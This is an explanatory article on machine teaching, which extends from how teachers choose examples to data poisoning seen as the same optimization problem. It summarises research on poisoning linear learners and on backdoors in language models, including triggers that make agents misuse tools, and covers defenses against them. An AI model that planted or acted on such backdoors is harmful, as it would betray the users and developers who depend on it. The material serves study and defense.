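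Suppose two students use ridge regression, one with λ = 1 and the other with λ = 3. The target is 2, and inputs can't exceed 1. As with an uncertain λ, no finite lesson is exact for both, so the teacher allows each an error of 0.1. If the teacher taught them separately, each would need only one example, (1, 4) for the first and (1, 8) for the second. To teach them together, the teacher needs 18 copies of an example with input 1 and label 2.22, which leave the first student at 2.1 and the second at 1.9. The teacher repeats the example because repetition, like a larger input, reduces the effect of λ.

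In general, the number of examples for such a class is

|θ*| · (λ_max − λ_min) / (2 × permitted error) − (λ_max + λ_min) / 2

rounded up, with a minimum of one unless the students are close enough to the target without any teaching. The number of students doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand more students with λ between 1 and 3 would fit into the same 18-example lesson, but one student with λ = 5 would lengthen it to 37. Zhu and colleagues find a similar dependence on spread for Bayesian students who start with different beliefs, and those students need still more examples if they hold their beliefs firmly.

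A school can teach a diverse class with fewer examples by dividing it into sections. Zhu and colleagues simulated 1,000 students with λ from 0.1 to 10, a target of 1 and a permitted error of 0.1. One lesson for everybody takes 45 examples. The best division has 12 sections of similar students and needs one example per section, or 12 in total. With one section per student, the total rises to 1,000. Assigning students at random is worse than not dividing them, because each section is then about as diverse as the whole class.

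Individual teaching comes out worse here because the total includes the teacher's effort. A student sees one example either way, and individual lessons would only remove an error the teacher had already decided to accept. A school that valued the extra accuracy, or had software that could give the lessons with almost no effort from the teacher, could reasonably prefer them. Zhu and colleagues don't suggest that real students are as simple as ridge regression, and they assume the teacher knows every student's λ.

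### How people choose examples

Human teachers don't start with the examples that classical theory prescribes. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a table from least to most graspable, then showed the robot as few as seemed necessary. The participants didn't know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

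According to teaching dimension theory, a teacher should use the two objects on either side of the boundary, but nobody began there. Twenty people started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five somewhere else. Nearly half then alternated between the two ends or otherwise worked inward from them, while most of the rest moved along the row in one direction. When asked why they had avoided the boundary, most said they wanted to start with clear examples.

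Khan and colleagues explain this by the effect of irrelevant features. A mug and a sofa differ in colour, shape and material as well as in graspability, and a learner who sees one of each can't know which difference counts. Their model learner picks at random from all the single-feature rules that fit the examples so far. If the two examples are near the boundary, very few of the fitting rules are about graspability and many are about irrelevant features, which give the right answer only half the time. If the two examples are extreme, more of the fitting rules are about graspability, so the learner is more likely to pick one.

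Let c be the total range of cut-offs on irrelevant features that still fit the examples. For a boundary at 0.5, the error is lowest if the teacher places the positive example at

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

and the negative one at 1 − a. With ten features, c averages 3 after two examples, so the best first pair is at 0.94 and 0.06. Irrelevant features rarely keep matching the labels by chance, so c falls quickly. With its average values, the positive examples in the next three pairs go to about 0.82, 0.70 and 0.61. The teacher therefore begins at the extremes and moves toward the boundary.

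The theory came after the observations, but it also makes the new prediction that without irrelevant features, c is zero and teaching should start at the boundary. In *Capacity, Learning, Teaching*, Zhu (2013) reports results for 32 people who taught with lines, which differ in little besides length. The boundary strategy was used by 56% of them, compared with none of the people who taught graspability.

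People may also judge a set of examples as a whole. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) uses criteria from methods that compress large training sets to examine whether human teachers look for diversity, for examples that jointly represent a category, or for both.

Teachers don't always choose the examples that learners need. Most people who taught with lines used the boundary strategy, yet Patil and colleagues' participants learned worst from lines clustered near the boundary. These results don't contradict each other, because a teacher who starts near the boundary can still move outward. But they are a reason to test a natural-looking lesson on students before relying on it.

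## Data poisoning as the same problem, and defenses against it

The teacher's optimization problem works just as well for a teacher with bad intentions. An attacker takes the teacher's place, and the target becomes the model the attacker wants, such as a spam filter that lets certain emails through. An attacker usually alters an existing training set, D₀, instead of writing a new one, so the teaching cost becomes the size of the change:

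minimize TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · Change(D, D₀), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

Mei and Zhu set out this version in the paper that introduced their gradient method. The cost can represent the attacker's work or the chance of getting caught, since a heavily altered training set is easier to notice. In *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), they also consider attackers who have no target model θ* and only want the learned model θ̂ to be as far as possible from the one D₀ would have produced. The attacker's risk function decreases as θ̂ moves away from that original model.

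Poisoning a model's training data changes the model itself, unlike altering the inputs to a finished model. A spammer who misspells "credit" to get past a filter affects only that email, but one who poisons the filter's training data changes how it classifies everybody's email until someone retrains it on clean data.

### Wine, spam and lake ice

Mei and Zhu tested their method on three public data sets, with made-up goals for the attacker.

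The first contains 1,600 wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score, which Mei and Zhu reduced to good or bad. The attacker could change the measurements but not the labels, and wanted an SVM trained on the data to predict quality from alcohol alone. Mei and Zhu created a target model by relabelling the wines according to whether their alcohol content was above average and training an SVM on them. The computed attack reached this target with an effort of 370, mostly by changing the alcohol values. A simpler attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point that the target model classifies with a safe margin, took an effort of 515, so the computed attack needed 28% less. Effort here is a scaled sum of squared changes, so the figures are mainly useful for comparison.

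The spam data has 4,601 emails, described by how often each of 57 words and characters appears. The learner was logistic regression, and the attacker wanted it to ignore the word "credit". Mei and Zhu got the target model by training on a copy of the data with every count of "credit" set to zero. Giving the learner that copy is an attack with an effort of 390. The attack they computed instead lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate email, with an effort of 232, 40% less.

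Neither simpler attack takes the learner's algorithm into account, so both are weak baselines. The spam attack also edits emails already in the training set, including legitimate ones, which a spammer who can only send new emails couldn't do.

The third data set records how many days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of −0.1 days a year, which indicates a warming trend. The attacker wants to hide the trend by making the slope zero or positive, and can change only the numbers of days. This problem has an exact solution, which depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change.

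### How the cost shapes the attack

A three-point example shows why. The points (−3, 3), (1, −1) and (2, −2) lie on a line with slope −1. Their x values sum to zero, so the least-squares slope is Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² = −14/14. If the attacker adds δᵢ to each label yᵢ, the slope becomes −1 + Σxᵢδᵢ/14, so flattening the line requires Σxᵢδᵢ = 14.

If the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, large changes are penalized disproportionately, so the best attack changes each label in proportion to its x. The changes are (−3, 1, 2), which make every label 0. If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes, they should change only the label of the point farthest from the average x, where each unit of change has the most effect. The first label changes by −14/3, from 3 to about −1.67, and the others stay the same.

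| Attack | Changes to the labels | Sum of squared changes | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point | −3, 1, 2 | 14 | 6 |
| One point | −14/3, 0, 0 | 21.8 | 4.67 |

Mei and Zhu found the same contrast in the lake record. When the attacker penalizes squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record until the trend is flat, but when the attacker penalizes absolute changes, it alters only the last year. If the slope is exactly −0.1, the same formula shows that the tilted record is never off by more than 5 days, while the single altered year gains about 172 days of ice. An analyst would probably notice the second attack and miss the first, so an attacker who cares about detection has to choose a penalty that reflects what the defender will check.

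Mei and Zhu's paper on submodular attacks covers flipped labels, which the gradient method can't handle. They give each training item a weight, which counts against the attacker's budget if its label is flipped, and a gain, which is how much the flip improves the fit between the data and the target model. Choosing flips within the budget is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, but a greedy method can guarantee at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible gain. In a test on 699 breast cancer records, where the attacker wanted to reverse the apparent effect of one cell feature on the diagnosis, the greedy method did far better than flipping labels at random. The guarantee covers only the gain, so the learner may still not reach the target model.

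### Attackers who know the learner

Mei and Zhu start by assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the learner. In the wine experiment, this includes the SVM's regularization setting.

Whether an attacker needs to know λ depends on the target slope. With the three points above, ridge regression returns a slope of Σxy/(14 + λ). The flattened labels make Σxy zero, so that attack succeeds for any λ. But an attacker who wants a slope of +1 has to know λ, just as a teacher does.

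Assuming that the attacker knows everything is less of a problem for a defender, because an attacker who knows less can't do more damage with the same effort and the same permitted changes. The optimal attack is therefore a worst case that a defender can use to judge how much protection a system needs. This requires an attack that really is optimal. The lake attack qualifies because it has an exact solution, but a gradient search that stops at a local optimum underestimates the danger. A defender can also be wrong about which changes are possible, for example by planning for edited emails when the attacker can add new ones.

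Exact worst cases are often too hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies the smallest number of label changes an attacker needs to get the desired result from a linear classifier. Finding this number is as hard as vertex cover, an NP-hard problem, so the paper computes lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bound matters most to a defender, because no attacker who can change only fewer labels than that will succeed.

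### Finding and repairing altered data

Mei and Zhu argue that robust learning solves a different problem from defending against training-set attacks. In the methods they discuss, the learner assumes that its training data are clean and that someone may have altered the test data within a certain distance. If an attacker has already changed the training data, the learner would guard against further changes to data that are already wrong, and would probably become too cautious to be useful. This objection doesn't apply to robust statistics, an older field whose methods limit the influence of bad training points. But those methods have trouble with errors that are consistent with one another, because no single point stands out.

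Mei and Zhu instead propose computing the optimal attack and having human analysts check the items it would most likely alter. For the lake, under the absolute cost, analysts would check the years at the ends of the record. For the spam filter, they would check legitimate emails that mention "credit" unusually often. But they have to guess the attacker's goal and cost correctly. If the attacker tilts the whole lake record instead, no single year looks suspicious.

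General-purpose filters, which don't need such guesses, can do badly. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises for a language model. The anomaly detectors were allowed to flag 2% of the data, about the true share of poison. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like normal, relevant exercises.

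A defender who has a few trusted items, whose labels are known to be right, can use the teacher's optimization problem to repair the rest of the data. The trusted items are too few to train a good model on their own. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) look for the smallest set of label changes that makes the learner predict the trusted items correctly. The learned model must also agree with the new training labels, which stops the method from making arbitrary label changes just to get the trusted items right. An expert then checks the items whose labels the method would change. The mathematics is the same as for an attack, including the implicit gradient, but the goal is to agree with the trusted items.

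In one test, Zhang and colleagues took 100 points from a noisy sine curve and turned one of its peaks upside down, which made 24 labels wrong. They gave the method three trusted points near one side of the peak. It flagged errors across the whole peak, while two simpler methods found only those close to the trusted points.

In a test on 400 images of handwritten digits, 133 of them mislabelled, the method used 160 trusted images and proposed the right label for more than half of the errors within the first 200 images it flagged. It also outperformed the alternatives on loan applications and income records, which earlier research had linked to bias against young applicants and women. Zhang and colleagues had to define the errors in these two datasets themselves. For the loan data, they trained a classifier on 620 older applicants and treated every disagreement with it as a mistake, which gave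 96 errors among 340 applicants. The method recovered that classifier's judgments well, but those judgments may not be fair. None of the errors came from an attacker who knew about the repair method and tried to get around it.

### Poisoned documents in language models

During pretraining, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of example answers and human preferences, a stage called post-training. Most research on poisoning these models concerns backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

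Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Since larger models train on more text, attacking them would then require more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number has to grow. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make it write gibberish after a trigger.

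At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share.

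Ridge regression suggests why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose a feature is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and k poisoned examples with the trigger have the label 1. The learner gives the trigger a weight of k/(k + λ), where λ is the strength of the ridge penalty. The number of clean examples doesn't change this weight, because examples without the trigger have no effect on it. With λ = 10, 90 poisoned examples bring the weight to 0.9. If λ grew in proportion to the size of the training set, the share would matter instead.

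The share also matters if the attacker wants to make the model worse at everything, because the clean data then counteracts the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that this damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share. In a simple smooth model, the power would be 2, because the poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to its share, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The measured powers weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues explain this exactly for a version of ridge regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, but the link to language models is still a hypothesis.

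The figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to every backdoor. Anthropic says its result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs testing a backdoor meant to make a 4-billion-parameter model misuse its software tools. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but no run with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only at about 1,000.

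Backdoors also have to survive later training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that carry out commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of test prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% with 1.7 billion and 93% with 4 billion.

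A different trigger was much less effective. In one run of the largest model, its success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues reduced the poison from 0.1% of the text to 2,500 documents. The gibberish experiment used a tenth as many documents, so a harder behaviour that must also survive post-training can need far more poison.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found, more reassuringly, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that clean training on human preferences almost eliminated backdoors planted during fine-tuning. But the backdoors came back if the preference data were poisoned too, in some cases with amounts of poison that had no effect on their own. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore miss the danger.

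### The number of documents as a teaching cost

The number of poisoned documents is a teaching cost, and the smallest number that makes a backdoor work would be the solution to the teacher's problem with a limit on risk. Souly and colleagues tried three numbers with one way of making the documents, rather than searching for that minimum. Their result puts the threshold for that method between 100 and 250 documents, though better documents might lower it.

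The choice of poisoned examples can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied which poisoned fine-tuning examples they used, while keeping the number of them, the model and the clean data the same. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Even their best sets may not be optimal, since there are about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 examples from 900, too many to test them all.

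The number also leaves out the work of getting documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13% of planted texts would survive collection and filtering. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant text on about 190,000 web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set.

The difficulty of an attack can even depend on data the attacker doesn't control. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained small models on poisoned examples that had little effect until the researchers added clean ones. In one experiment, 7% of answers to prompts with the trigger were misaligned after training on poison alone, about the same as without training. The rate was 16% when four-fifths of the data was clean.

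They explain this with a regression model. Suppose every poisoned example contains both a certain task and the trigger, and has the label 1. Because the two always appear together, ridge regression with a tiny λ gives each a weight of ½. Adding clean examples of the same task, without the trigger and with the label 0, pushes the task's weight to 0 and the trigger's to 1. Clarke and colleagues think that in their experiments the task gets most of the credit at first, so the trigger starts with less than half. Defenders who inspect parts of a training set separately can therefore miss a backdoor that appears only when the parts are combined.

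None of the optimality results for linear learners carries over to language models, because their training isn't convex and the attacker wants a behaviour rather than exact parameters. The attacker also rarely knows the rest of the training data. The framework still describes the problem, but for language models, researchers have only measured how well particular attacks work.

### Defending a language model

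Hu and colleagues recommend considering where pretraining data come from and giving less weight to anonymous web text. But a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison, because a small amount is enough for an attack to work. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, for example by restricting what it can access or asking a person to confirm risky commands. Such checks don't depend on recognizing the trigger. The detector in *SilentCall* caught every malicious tool call in a test of about 10,000 calls. It also flagged 1.73% of the harmless calls and added an average delay of about half a second.

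Certified defenses prove a lower bound on the number of training examples an attacker must change to affect the output, while a successful attack establishes an upper bound. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends these guarantees from single words to whole phrases, and to specific harmful outputs such as an unwanted money transfer. The method takes a lot of computation, and training only part of the model makes it faster but weakens the guarantee.
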